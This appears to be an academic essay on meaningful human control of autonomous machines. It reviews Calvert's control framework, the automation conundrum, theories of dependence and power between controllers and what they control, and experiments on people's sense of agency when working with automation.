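Kuilman and colleagues don't give a definite yes or no, mainly because nobody has said what these assistants are for. An automated car has a fairly definite job, so engineers can list its duties. An assistant might do anything from buying a birthday present to negotiating an employment contract, and there are no standards to measure it against. Companies were still developing these products and describing them vaguely when Kuilman and colleagues wrote, so part of this difficulty may shrink as the products become better defined.

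Even with a clear job description, it would still be hard to decide whether an assistant should follow what its user wants now or what the user would want with more time and knowledge. The second might produce better results, but the user would find the assistant's choices harder to understand and so would be less able to tell when to step in. For example, the user might accept a bad job offer because they assume the assistant knows best. If the assistant explained every choice, the user would lose the time it was supposed to save them.

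An assistant could also be under meaningful control without being under its user's control. In one of their examples, an assistant leaves flights out of a travel plan because other people's preferences outweigh the user's wish to arrive quickly. The user could end up on a twelve-hour train journey, but the assistant is still acting on somebody's reasons, and the theory only requires that somebody be in control. Describing a system as "under human control" is therefore incomplete, just as "autonomous" is, unless we specify which human and in what respect.

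### From principle to procedure

Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, tries to make the idea usable by engineers. He draws nine principles from work on weapons, driving and healthcare. The most useful one here distinguishes proximal control, which is close to the machine's operation and works over short periods, from distal control, which is further away and slower.

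His framework has three layers. The machine and its user are at the centre, perhaps with a remote supervisor. The middle layer contains the designers, the people who train users and the machine's working environment. The outer layer contains regulators, government and society. For the delivery robot, the dispatcher has proximal control, while the manufacturer that sends software updates and a council that bans robots from a shopping street have distal control.

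Calvert then sets out a five-part procedure. First, the engineer lists the sub-systems and marks each as proximal or distal. Second, the engineer examines who can control the machine during operation, and third, who influences it from further away. In the fourth part, tracing, the engineer follows the chain of control from each person to the machine and checks whether that person has the knowledge and ability to act. In the fifth, tracking, the engineer asks how the machine's behaviour will come to match human reasons.

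The procedure gives much more definite guidance about people than about machines. Calvert and others had already proposed a way to score how far each person involved with an automated car can exert meaningful control. By the paper's own account, tracking is harder to capture, and the technical design that would secure it is outside the paper's scope. An engineer who followed the procedure would have a good idea of who could intervene, but much less idea of whether the robot would pull over for an ambulance.

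### The automation conundrum

So far, the person at the higher level has been able to step in when necessary. Mica Endsley, who studies how people work with automated systems, doubts this will last as machines improve. In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), a review of decades of research, she describes an "automation conundrum". As designers add autonomy to a system and it becomes more reliable, its operators become less aware of what is going on and less likely to be able to take over when needed.

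A dispatcher is probably less prepared to take over from a robot that rarely needs help. A dispatcher whose robot gets stuck twice a day watches the screen and knows the streets, but one whose robot gets stuck twice a year is likely to be doing something else when the alarm goes off. They then have to work out where the robot is, what it was doing and why it stopped, after months without driving it by hand. Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) describes related problems.

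Road accidents provide some evidence. Flemisch and colleagues describe an "unsafe valley" between levels 2 and 3 of the standard six-level scale for automated driving. At level 2 the car can steer and brake, but the driver must pay attention throughout. At level 3 the car drives itself under certain conditions. A car in the valley drives well enough for people to stop watching, but not well enough for that to be safe. Their example is Tesla's Autopilot, a level 2 system. In 2018 an automated Uber test car with a safety driver on board killed a pedestrian, and the driver's complacency was central to the investigation.

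These cases show that the conundrum is real, but not how steeply awareness falls as reliability rises.

One reply is to design the machine so that people stay involved. Endsley's own guidelines include keeping the system simple, making its workings visible, and automating routine tasks rather than higher-level thinking. These measures probably help, but Shneiderman, who is as optimistic about design as anyone cited here, lists fading skills and the difficulty of staying vigilant among the questions he can't yet answer.

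The conundrum is also conditional. In *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, Endsley says it will persist as long as success requires human oversight and intervention. Nobody needs to take over from an airbag, for example, and lift passengers today don't have to be ready to do the job that human operators once did.

Whether a change improves control also depends on what we count. Suppose a robot goes wrong on a fraction p of its trips and the dispatcher catches a fraction c of those failures in time, so a fraction p(1 − c) of trips end badly. If the robot fails once in 100 trips and the dispatcher catches 90 per cent of the failures, one trip in 1,000 ends badly. If the firm then buys a better robot that fails once in 1,000 trips, and the dispatcher gets bored and catches only half of the failures, one trip in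 2,000 ends badly. Parcels now reach the chosen destination more reliably, even though the dispatcher has become much worse at taking over.

The result can reverse with different numbers. If the original dispatcher caught 99 per cent of failures, only one trip in 10,000 ended badly, and five times as many do with the better robot. So the conundrum shows that people can lose control overall when a machine improves, though they don't always. A firm that measures only the robot's failures will not notice when this happens.

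I think the strongest reply is that some kinds of control don't depend on anyone paying attention. Calvert describes three policies that Amoroso and Tamburrini proposed for weapons. Under "boxed autonomy", a person confines the weapon to an operational box beforehand. Under "denied autonomy", a person controls every critical event, and under "supervised autonomy", a person watches at all times and steps in when required. The conundrum affects supervised autonomy most. It hardly affects boxed autonomy, because a rule that keeps a machine out of playgrounds works just as well while the dispatcher is asleep.

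But someone has to choose the box in advance, and they will not think of everything. The power to stop is also weaker than it looks, because although pressing a button takes no driving skill, knowing when to press it takes the awareness that Endsley says is fading. Moving the controller further away doesn't solve this. Shneiderman imagines regional centres that supervise thousands of cars, as air traffic controllers do with planes, but their staff would also spend most of their time watching cars that were driving well. Distal control through regulation and software updates needs less vigilance, but it is often prompted by an accident and so comes too late to prevent it.

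### Compatible or complementary?

These arguments show that control and autonomy are compatible. A photographer can choose the picture while the camera sets the aperture, and a rider can choose which village to ride to while the horse chooses where to put its feet. The conundrum limits this compatibility but doesn't eliminate it.

Whether they are complementary, so that more of one raises the amount or usefulness of the other, is harder to settle, partly because authors use the word for other things. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, writes of complementarity between people and AI, but means that their abilities complement each other, which is compatible with either side having very little freedom. Liu and Xu say that meaningful human control becomes more crucial as systems gain autonomy. That is a claim about how much we need control, and needing more of something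 doesn't produce it. (A faster car makes good brakes more important, but it doesn't come with them.)

There is still a decent case for complementarity in one direction, since a machine's latitude can increase a person's control. Anti-lock brakes give the driver more control over the car's path because they don't wait for the driver's foot. The tracking condition supports the same conclusion. A landmine has only one response, so it can't respond to the difference between a soldier and a child. A device that could would need at least two possible behaviours and some way of choosing between them. A machine therefore can't track much without latitude, but latitude isn't enough, because the robot that rolls a die for its route has plenty of it and tracks nothing.

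With the pain pump, control runs in the other direction, from the machine to the patient. The pump blocks a second dose for 6 to 10 minutes and caps the total over a few hours. Controlling the worst outcome in this way makes it safe to leave the other choices to the patient. The limits do take some choices away, but no sensible hospital would let patients dose themselves without them.

Both cases concern the freedom to choose means. None of these authors shows that a machine with more freedom to choose its own goals gives people more control, and the example of the horse that would rather be in its stable suggests the opposite. The case for complementarity also rests so far on examples and reasoning rather than measurement. Shneiderman has no objective measures of control and autonomy, so he asks for ones tied to particular tasks.

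Even people who favour combining high autonomy with human control stop relying on that combination where the stakes are highest. Liu and Xu would let AI systems decide routine, low-risk matters alone and require human supervision for moderate risks. In surgery or the use of weapons, they would limit AI to a supporting role and leave the final decision to a person. This limit need not reduce a surgeon's control. Shneiderman describes a surgical robot that lets the surgeon make more precise cuts in hard-to-reach organs but does not choose where to cut.

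## Whether a controller depends on what it controls

A surgeon who can make some cuts only with a robot's help controls the robot and also needs it. The example of the dispatcher with two delivery robots suggests that not every controller ends up needing what it controls, but a general answer requires a closer look at what it means to depend on someone.

### Dependence theory

Castelfranchi, Miceli and Cesta (1992), in *Dependence Relations among Autonomous Agents*, take a first step towards a theory of dependence that a computer could use. They distinguish social from non-social dependence, and one-sided from two-sided dependence. They also connect dependence with influence. If A depends on B, we can predict that A will want to influence B and that B has some power to influence A.

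Jaime Sichman and colleagues built on this in 1994 with dependence networks, which let agents keep track of who could help whom. Each agent stores a description of every agent, including itself, that lists its goals, the actions it can perform, the resources it controls and its plans. *A Formal View of Social Dependence Networks* (d'Inverno and Luck, 1996) restates the definitions in a formal language. An agent has autonomy of action for a goal if it can perform every action in at least one plan for that goal. It has autonomy of resources if it owns every resource that at least one such plan requires. An agent without autonomy of action depends on any agent that can perform an action in its plans, and the rule for resources is similar. At the locked gate, the delivery robot depends on the dispatcher for a resource, the code. If it can't lift parcels, it depends on a warehouse worker for an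 action.

An agent counts as fully autonomous for a goal if it has both kinds of autonomy. This definition has a small flaw, because the two kinds can come from different plans. Suppose a robot has two plans for reaching an island. It can drive over the bridge but has no toll pass, and it has a ferry ticket but can't climb the ramp. It counts as fully autonomous because it can perform every action in the bridge plan and owns every resource in the ferry plan, but it can't carry out either plan. The definition should require that the agent can perform every action and owns every resource in the same plan.

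All this follows Castelfranchi and Falcone's view that dependence is the opposite of autonomy. *Analysis of Perceived Helpfulness in Adaptive Autonomous Agent Populations*, by Frasheri, Cürüklü and Ekström, applies this view to any agent that relies on another for ability, knowledge or external resources. It applies to controllers too. A dispatcher who needs a robot's wheels to deliver parcels is not autonomous from the robot in that task, however many controls the dispatcher has. In this theory, reverse dependence is the controller's lack of autonomy from the party it controls.

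D'Inverno and Luck point out that if autonomy means self-sufficiency, a pocket calculator is autonomous, because it has everything it needs to add numbers. They would reserve the word for agents that generate their own goals, but they accept that it is useful for an agent to know when it can do a task without help.

### Possible help and real need

In *DEPINT*, Sichman (1998) gives the example of a research laboratory where a telecommunications expert and a signal-processing expert each have to review an article in the other's field. They depend on each other for different goals. Sichman calls this reciprocal dependence, and it leads to an exchange. When two agents need each other for the same goal, the dependence is mutual and leads to cooperation. The telecommunications expert also has to review an article on software engineering, but nobody in the laboratory can do that, so the expert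 has nobody to depend on and cannot achieve the goal.

A third researcher wants to write about multi-agent systems but can't use LaTeX, the typesetting program. Both experts can, and neither needs anything from this researcher, so Sichman's method records a one-sided dependence on each of them. But the researcher doesn't need either expert in particular, since either of them or a junior colleague can do the typesetting.

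d'Inverno and Luck raise a related objection. If B could perform an action in one of A's plans, this shows only that B might be able to help. They propose that A really depends on B only if every plan A has for the goal contains an action that B can perform and A can't:

for every plan p, there is an action x in p such that B can do x and A cannot

This is a clear improvement, because A no longer counts as dependent on B when A has another plan that it could carry out alone. But it doesn't solve the typesetting problem. Every plan for the article includes typesetting, which the researcher can't do but either expert can, so the researcher still counts as dependent on both. A needs B only if every plan contains an action that B can perform and nobody else available can.

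The difference affects whether a controller counts as dependent on what it controls. Under d'Inverno and Luck's improved definition, a dispatcher who can't carry parcels depends on each of the two robots, but under the stricter one, the dispatcher depends on neither as long as both are working.

### Emerson's principle

The sociologist Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, had already connected dependence with power. He argued that nobody is powerful in general, because power belongs to a relation between two parties, who may be people or groups. A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. B's dependence on A rises with how much B cares about goals that A can help or hinder, and falls as B finds other ways to reach them. Emerson's principle is that the two are equal:

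P_AB = D_BA

P_AB is A's power over B, and D_BA is B's dependence on A. Suppose a courier has rent to pay and only one firm in town is hiring. The courier depends heavily on the firm, so the firm can demand night shifts.

The equation describes the courier's dependence on the firm. It doesn't measure how much the firm needs this courier, who may be one of forty, so anyone who cites Emerson to show that controllers depend on those they control is reading it backwards. The firm's dependence appears in a second equation, P_BA = D_AB, where the courier's power over the firm equals the firm's dependence on the courier. The two dependences can both be high, as with a couple who run a shop together, both low, or very unequal.

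*An Empirical Investigation of the Relationship Between Perceived Position Power* asked 53 managers how much power their position gave them and how much they depended on others. Managers who reported more dependence tended to report less power. This fits the second equation but supports it only mildly, because the answers are self-reports and the result is a correlation.

Emerson does, however, give a reason to expect some reverse dependence to develop over time. He thinks unequal relations are unstable, because the stronger party is tempted to use its advantage and the weaker party then looks for relief. There are four ways to restore the balance. The courier can care less about the job or find another employer, but neither makes the firm more dependent. The firm can also come to care more about what the courier provides, which Emerson associates with giving the stronger party status. A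 manager who gets used to the couriers' admiration may hate to lose them. Or the firm can lose its alternatives, typically because the weaker parties form a coalition. If all forty couriers agree to strike together, the firm can no longer replace one with another.

Control can make the controller depend on the people controlled, through admiration or a strike. Emerson doesn't claim that it must, and says one has to look at the particular case to predict which of the four responses will occur. A delivery robot doesn't respond to control in any of these ways.

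Power in Emerson's sense works through what the other party wants, so the principle also doesn't fit control that is purely physical, as a good deal of control over machines is. The halt button cuts the electricity to the robot's motor, and it would work just as well if the robot had no goals for the dispatcher to help or hinder.

### Control without reverse dependence

A controller can control something without depending on it. For example, if the dispatcher has a second robot in reserve, it can halt and direct the first without needing that robot to deliver a parcel.

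The dispatcher still depends on having one of the two robots, but this dependence is on the pair and gives neither robot any importance of its own. Nobody can control a robot that doesn't respond, so every controller also depends on the controlled party for control, but only if control itself is treated as the goal. The dispatcher wants a parcel at the harbour and would happily give up control of the first robot if the parcel got there some other way.

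Reverse dependence comes back if we add some premises:

- The controller has a goal that needs something the controlled party does or holds.
- There is no substitute at a price, and within a time, that the controller can accept.
- The controlled party's contribution can fail, or the controlled party can withhold it.

If A's goal needs B's contribution and nothing can substitute for it, A depends on B by definition. That dependence matters when B might fail or refuse. A builder depends on bricks staying solid overnight, but has no reason to worry about it.

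Whether the premises hold depends on the goal. If the dispatcher only wants to keep the robot out of a school playground, halting it is enough, and the dispatcher needs only its brakes to work. Timing also matters, because a second robot two hours away is a good substitute for delivering a book but not hot soup. And since Emerson counts the cost of alternatives as part of dependence, a dispatcher whose only backup is an expensive helicopter depends heavily on the robot.

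None of the premises is about how much control there is. A dispatcher who controls a single robot in fine detail may need it badly, while one who has twenty robots and can only halt them may not need any particular robot. More control can even reduce the risk, because a dispatcher who can steer the robot by hand when its navigation fails relies less on that navigation.

### Depending on a tool and depending on a partner

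A carpenter depends on a saw being in working order, while a restaurant owner depends on a cook being both able and willing to cook. The carpenter can sharpen or replace a blunt saw, but the owner may have to offer more money to keep a cook who threatens to leave on a Saturday night.

The controlled party has bargaining power only if the controller depends on its willingness to help and it can make that help conditional on getting something. A robot with a flat battery won't move, but no offer or threat would change that. A horse that stops at a bridge is an intermediate case, because the rider may be able to coax it across, but the horse never set terms.

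Some programs can refuse to help others without seeking anything in return. In the first model that Frasheri and colleagues simulated, each agent has a certain probability of accepting a request for help. That probability falls if the agent has been dropping too many of its own tasks. An agent that gets no answer still attempts the task alone, but with a lower chance of success.

A controller may also depend on the willingness of someone it doesn't control. Suppose the delivery robot stops working whenever its software licence expires. The dispatcher needs the robot to work, which depends on the manufacturer's willingness to renew the licence. When the manufacturer doubles the fee, the bargaining power belongs to the manufacturer, which the dispatcher never controlled, even though the robot may seem to have gained power over the dispatcher.

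### Hegel's master and bondsman

The most famous case for reverse dependence is a passage in G. W. F. Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807). Two people each want the other to recognise them as free and independent. They fight until one gives in out of fear of death and becomes the other's bondsman. The bondsman then works on the land and materials, and the master enjoys what the bondsman produces.

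But the master's victory goes wrong. The recognition he fought for now comes from someone he treats as hardly more than a thing, so it isn't worth what he wanted it to be. Meanwhile, the bondsman shapes things with his own hands, sees his abilities in the results and gains a sense of independence that the master lacks. (Some philosophers, such as John McDowell, read the two figures as aspects of one mind, but the version with two people is the one that bears on control.)

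The master depends on the bondsman for labour and recognition. His dependence on the bondsman's labour is weaker than it looks. If he can easily replace the bondsman, he depends on bondsmen in general, much as the dispatcher depends on robots, and this particular bondsman has no power over him unless all the bondsmen act together.

Recognition is the stronger case, because the controller needs an act from the other party that control can't produce. The master can force the bondsman to bow, but not to respect him freely. Replacing the bondsman wouldn't help, because the next one would be in the same position. An equal could give the master the respect he wants, but an equal is someone he doesn't control. So the more completely he controls the people around him, the fewer of them can satisfy him.

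Hegel's argument works only because the master wants recognition. The dispatcher wants a parcel delivered and doesn't care about the robot's recognition. The argument therefore doesn't show that control creates dependence, but it does explain why some people with a great deal of control remain needy, such as a dictator who wants his people's love and not just their taxes.

### Bainbridge's ironies

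In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge considers operators who supervise automatic control systems in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a process partly because they consider people unreliable, but they leave the operator with the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, including taking over when the system fails. Automation also gives the operator fewer chances to practise, so both manual skill and knowledge of the process fade. Bainbridge observes that many automated plants of her time relied on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have this experience.

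Endsley's conundrum, that people are less ready to take over as systems become more reliable, is closely related, but Bainbridge's argument bears more directly on dependence because it explains how a machine can come to have no substitute. When the plant was first automated, the operator could do the machine's job. Twenty years later, the operator may never have run the plant by hand. The firm then can't do without the machine, even though the operator still has every control that the first operator had.

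An operator's loss of skill under automation is the best case for reverse dependence between people and machines, because it doesn't require the machine to want anything or the operator to want the machine's respect. The skill fades because the operator isn't controlling the plant from moment to moment. The dependence comes from handing over the work while keeping the authority to stop it. An operator who ran the plant by hand every day would have more direct control over it and would depend less on the automation.

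The process can also be reversed, though this takes regular practice. Bainbridge suggests letting operators take manual control for a short period on each shift or, failing that, having them practice on a simulator. Similarly, the dispatcher could drive the robot by hand every Friday to stay able to navigate without it. The dispatcher would still need another vehicle to replace the robot's wheels.

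### Dependence as a favour

Grossi and Turrini (2011), in *Dependence in games and dependence games*, bring dependence into game theory, the mathematics of situations where the result for each party depends on what the others do. A combination of strategies, one for each player, determines the outcome. In any given outcome, player i depends on player j if j's strategy is the best one *for i*, given what everyone else is doing. In symbols, let σ be the combination of strategies, σ_j the part that j plays and σ_−j everyone else's part. Then i depends on j if, for every other strategy σ′_j that j could play,

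o(σ) ≽ᵢ o(σ′_j, σ_−j)

where o gives the outcome and ≽ᵢ means that i likes the first outcome at least as much as the second. In other words, j is doing i a favour.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, two players each get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. When both cooperate, each plays the strategy that is best for the other, so each depends on the other. Each could do better by defecting, so cooperation won't last without an agreement. When both defect, each plays the strategy that is best for itself, and neither depends on the other.

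Grossi and Turrini prove that an outcome has this kind of reciprocity exactly when the players could make it stable by exchanging strategies. They illustrate this with a puzzle about two horsemen. A passer-by offers $100 to the owner of the *slower* horse in a race, so both men hold their horses back and the race never ends. A second passer-by advises them to swap horses. Each man then rides the other's horse as fast as he can, because that makes his own more likely to lose.

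The swap shows how control can *remove* a dependence. At first, each man needs the other to ride fast, which the other has no reason to do. After the swap, each controls the horse he wants to speed up, so he no longer depends on the other man's willingness. He still depends on the horse's ability to run, and perhaps a little on its willingness.

The definition works well for favours, but it is a poor test of whether one agent needs another. Suppose a courier could deliver a parcel early, late or not at all, and delivers it late. The dispatcher would have preferred early delivery, so the courier's strategy wasn't best for the dispatcher. By the definition, the dispatcher therefore didn't depend on the courier, even though the parcel wouldn't have arrived without the courier. Under the definition, an agent can also count as dependent when it needs nothing from the other. If the courier chooses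 which song to hum and the dispatcher doesn't mind, every song is equally good for the dispatcher, who therefore counts as depending on the courier for the humming.

### The logic of propositional control

Wiebe van der Hoek and Michael Wooldridge approach the matter from the other side in "On the Logic of Cooperation and Propositional Control" (2005). They describe the world with statements that are either true or false, and each basic statement belongs to one agent, which alone decides whether it is true. The formula ◇_A φ means that A can make φ true by changing only its own statements while all the others stay as they are. A controls φ if it can make φ true and can also make it false:

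◇_A φ and ◇_A ¬φ

Suppose the dispatcher has one robot. The dispatcher decides whether the robot has permission to go (g), and the robot decides whether to make the trip (r). The parcel arrives exactly when both are true, so delivery is g ∧ r. If r is true, the dispatcher controls delivery, because giving permission makes it happen and refusing permission prevents it. If r is false, permission makes no difference, so the dispatcher has lost control of delivery without doing anything.

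A stronger kind of ability doesn't depend on what the others do. The formula ◇_A □_B φ means that A can set its own statements so that φ is true whatever B does. The dispatcher can guarantee *non-delivery* by refusing permission, but neither it nor the robot can guarantee delivery. The robot can also prevent delivery. As with Virgo and colleagues' regulators, nothing in the formula g ∧ r identifies either of them as the controller.

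In the counterexample, a second robot changes the condition for delivery to (g₁ ∧ r₁) ∨ (g₂ ∧ r₂), where the dispatcher decides the permissions g₁ and g₂, and each robot decides whether to make its own trip, r₁ or r₂. The dispatcher and the second robot together can now guarantee delivery whatever the first robot does. The dispatcher still decides whether the first robot may go, but no longer depends on it for delivery.

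The logic also suggests a definition of dependence. A depends on B for φ if φ is one of A's goals and all the agents together can bring φ about but can't guarantee it without B. This covers the need for B's act, the lack of a substitute and the possibility that B won't act. But A's goals have to be specified separately, because the logic describes what agents can do, not what they want. Grossi and Turrini's games do include what each player wants, but they don't distinguish needing someone from benefiting from them.

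The two approaches do agree on the horsemen. In a later extension of the logic, which van der Hoek and Wooldridge developed with Dirk Walther, agents can transfer control of statements to one another, and swapping horses is such a transfer. But neither approach distinguishes a robot that can't move from a courier who won't, and in the logic r is false in both cases.

### Dependence between people and machines

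*Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 2022) extends dependence networks to societies of people and artificial agents, and separates ability from willingness. For each task, an agent has a degree of ability and a degree of willingness, both between 0 and 1, and it succeeds only if both are above a high threshold. An agent can therefore fail because it is unable to do the task, like a robot with a flat battery, or because it is unwilling, like a courier on strike.

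They also distinguish two patterns of dependence on several helpers. In OR-dependence, any one helper is enough, and in AND-dependence, the agent needs them all. The dispatcher has OR-dependence on two robots that can each deliver the parcel. If the first robot can only carry the parcel to the river and the second can only carry it across, the dispatcher has AND-dependence, and the delivery stops if either robot breaks down. Adding a robot therefore reduces the dispatcher's dependence if it can replace the others, but increases it if the delivery requires that robot too.

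Their definition of dependence is looser than the one used so far because it includes cases where an agent could manage alone but less conveniently. A dispatcher who could walk the parcel over but prefers to send a robot would count as dependent. This definition makes reverse dependence much more common, but mostly by including soft interdependence, which Johnson and colleagues distinguish from real need.

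Falcone and Castelfranchi then measure an agent's power to negotiate by counting the agents that can do what it needs *and* that need something from it in return. Each one's contribution is divided by 1 + p, where p is the number of competing requests for its help. For a dispatcher, a courier with no other offers counts fully, while a courier that three other firms also want counts as a quarter. A robot that needs nothing from the dispatcher adds nothing, however useful it is, because the dispatcher has nothing to offer it in exchange.

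Objective dependence holds whether or not anyone knows about it, but agents act on the dependence they *believe* in. A dispatcher with two robots who doesn't realise that the second one's battery has died depends on the first without knowing it, and may send it on a risky errand. Another dispatcher might pay one courier extra in the belief that only that courier knows the way to the harbour, when any of the couriers could find it. The courier can take advantage of this mistake only by knowing or guessing what the dispatcher believes.

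An agent can also make another dependent on it by taking away an ability or resource, creating a desire that the other can't satisfy alone, or making competitors look worse. In each case, changing what the other believes may be enough. These methods change how much the other wants something or how else it could get it, the two quantities in Emerson's definition. A robot manufacturer could use all three on a dispatcher without changing the dispatcher's halt button. It could remove the manual controls from the next model, advertise a service that only its robots offer, and cast doubt on a rival's safety record.

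The account is a semi-formal theory, and Falcone and Castelfranchi leave autonomy for future work. It also requires a lot of the machines, which need some ability to represent what others believe and want. A delivery robot without that ability can be indispensable to its dispatcher but can't exploit the dispatcher's dependence. A program would meet the conditions for bargaining if it had a goal its user could help with and could tell when the user had no alternative, even if the user could still switch it off.

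## How feeling in control differs from having control

People can be wrong about whether they have control. If the radio link to a delivery robot fails overnight, the dispatcher still feels in control the next morning, until they press the halt button and the robot keeps driving. Psychologists call the feeling of being in control the sense of agency.

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, describe the comparator model, the most widely accepted explanation of the feeling of control. In this model, a person predicts what an action will lead to and compares the prediction with what they then perceive. The closer the match, the stronger the feeling. But events can also match a prediction by luck or because somebody else arranged them, so the model gives a reason to expect that people will sometimes feel in control when they aren't.

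### Ratings and time estimates

The simplest way to measure the sense of agency is to ask people how much control they felt. The answers are easy to interpret, but in *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability*, Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023) point out that people may rationalise after the event or give the answer that sounds best.

Many researchers measure the sense of agency through intentional binding, which doesn't require asking people whether they feel in control. When someone presses a key and a tone follows, the gap between the two feels shorter than the same gap after an involuntary movement. If the tone comes after 1,000 milliseconds and the person judges the gap to be 850 milliseconds, the binding is −150 milliseconds. Researchers usually interpret greater shortening as a stronger sense of agency.

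In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) used both measures in a flight simulator. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, none of them expert at flying, supervised an aircraft on a planned route. Whenever another aircraft got in the way, theirs needed a new heading. At the lowest level of automation, the participant chose the heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it. The computer chose the heading at the second level, also set it at the third, and also pressed the button at the highest. Participants then estimated the delay between the button press and a message about whether the manoeuvre had worked. After every nine trials, they rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 to 3.

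With each step of automation, the estimated delays grew longer and the ratings fell. The correlation between the two measures, calculated separately for each person, averaged −0.84. This is weaker evidence of a link than it looks, because each person's correlation rests on only four points, one per level of automation, and two quantities that both change steadily with automation will correlate strongly even if nothing else connects them. Automation also made a significant difference to the estimates only when the real delay was 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds, not when it was 750.

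Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes (2021), in *Sense of Agency in Human-Machine Interaction*, found a similar gradual loss in a simpler online task with 180 people. Some pressed a key to trigger a tone whenever they liked, some pressed it after an alert from the computer, and the rest heard a tone that the computer triggered. Everyone tried to reproduce the delay before the tone. On average, the people who acted freely made it 29 milliseconds too short, those who acted on an alert made it 31 too long, and those who only listened made it 84 too long. People therefore seem to keep some sense of agency when a computer prompts their action. But the errors had a standard deviation of roughly 400 milliseconds, so binding is almost useless for finding out whether a particular operator feels in control, though it can help compare conditions.

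### What binding measures

Berberian and colleagues treat binding as a measure of the sense of agency. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* cites the same flight result as evidence that automation also weakens people's perception of the causal link between an action and its effect. Vantrepotte and colleagues suggest that binding reflects how much mental effort people think a task needs.

Their own experiment is a good reason to separate binding from felt control. They analysed data from 34 people, who watched a cloud of moving dots and pressed an arrow key to avoid it. The participants chose the direction on half the trials, and on the other half they had to press the key the computer had picked. The computer's accuracy was set lower than, about equal to or higher than the participants', and on half the trials it displayed its confidence. A sound followed each key press, and the participants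 estimated the delay between the two.

Binding was strongest with the least accurate computer, at −159 milliseconds, and weakest with the most accurate, at −127. Yet people found the most accurate computer the most useful, rating it 67 on average, compared with 45 for the least accurate. This fits the idea that binding reflects effort, since a less accurate computer needs more watching.

Another result is harder to reconcile with the usual view that binding simply measures felt control. When the computer displayed no confidence figure, binding was stronger if the computer imposed the choice (−156) than if the person chose freely (−121). On that view, people would have felt more in control when the computer chose for them.

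Effort alone can't explain binding either. Zanatto and colleagues also had people remember either two or eight letters during the task. Among those who acted on an alert, remembering eight letters weakened binding, and the average error rose from 2 to 61 milliseconds. So effort spent on something else seems to affect binding differently from effort spent on the action itself. The number of letters never affected anyone's control over the tone.

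Binding is probably better evidence that a person was involved in an action than that they felt in control of it. Ratings have faults, but they are at least about felt control.

The choice of measure may also explain an apparent contradiction. Chen and Zhang found that felt control *rose* with a system's reliability. In one of their experiments, 51 students watched a balloon inflate on a screen and decided when to stop it. Each pump earned them money, but they lost it all if the balloon burst. A warning appeared in 80, 50 or 20 per cent of rounds, depending on the system's reliability. The average ratings of control were 3.9, 3.7 and 3.5 out of 7, respectively.

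Chen and Zhang attribute the difference between their results and those of the dot experiment to the type of error. Their system sometimes failed to give a warning, whereas the unreliable computer in the dot experiment, as they interpret it, raised false alarms. That may be part of the reason, but they also used ratings, while Vantrepotte and colleagues used binding. The warning also gave people real control. It came when the balloon had reached 45 to 55 per cent of its limit, so a warning at pump 30 meant the balloon would burst between about pumps 55 and 67. Without a warning, it could burst anywhere from pump 20 to pump 80. Anyone who had learned how the warning worked had good reason to feel more in control when it was likely to appear.

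### When help increases the feeling

The flight experiment suggests that the more the machine does, the less control the person feels. But help from a machine can also make people feel more in control. Vantrepotte and colleagues describe a pointing task by Wen and colleagues in which people felt more in control when the computer ignored their wrong commands than when it carried out every command.

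Kille, Hagemann and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Variability in Human–Machine Interaction Experience*, found the same with physical help. They analysed data from 41 people who used a robot arm to move a simulated 50-kilogram weight between targets. People rated their sense of agency at 4.8 out of 7 without help, and at 5.4 and 5.5 with two kinds of help. Their average error at the target fell from 2.4 centimetres to 0.7 and 0.6.

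The comparator model can account for this. A machine that corrects a slip brings the result closer to what the person meant to do. It also gives the person more control over where the weight ends up, because control requires reaching a chosen result reliably. But the experimenters chose the targets that the machine pulled towards. Anyone who wanted to stop halfway would have had to pull against the machine, and the experiment doesn't show how much control they would have felt.

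Too much automation may weaken people's sense of control even as it improves their performance. Vantrepotte and colleagues report that *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency during continuous action* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021) found that low to medium automation raised both felt control and performance. Above 90 per cent automation, felt control fell although performance kept improving, apparently because people could no longer credit themselves with the result.

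### Which part the machine takes, and who is behind it

Which part of the task the machine takes matters more than how much it does. In *Fitts' List Revisited*, Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025) had 26 people remove marks from a surface with a tool on a robot arm, a simplified version of polishing an aircraft part. The task had two parts, moving the tool to the right place and pressing with the right force, and each person tried all four ways of dividing them with the robot. When the robot did both, the person supervised and pressed a button if it strayed, which the researchers made it do from time to time.

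| Who moves the tool | Who presses down | Felt autonomy (median, 1 to 21) | Frustration (median, 0 to 100) | Usefulness of the system (mean, −2 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 20.5 | 24 | 0.18 |
| Person | Robot | 18.5 | 29 | 1.04 |
| Robot | Person | 6.5 | 66 | −0.01 |
| Robot | Robot | 4.5 | 10 | 0.66 |

People's felt autonomy fell by 2 points when they gave up control of the force and by 14 when they gave up control of the position. Mol and colleagues suggest that position matters more because it determines where the tool goes and so directs progress towards the goal, while force only adjusts how hard the tool works once it gets there. Similarly, a dispatcher would probably mind losing the choice of destination much more than losing the choice of speed.

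Whether another person is involved also affects how much control people feel they have. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people at an American university to imagine using four household robots and rate their sense of agency with each on a five-point scale. A statistical model of the answers gave ratings of 3.4 for a robot steered remotely by the user, 2.5 for one that works alone after the user teaches it, 1.5 for a fully autonomous one programmed by its manufacturer, and about 1.4 for one steered remotely by a hired professional.

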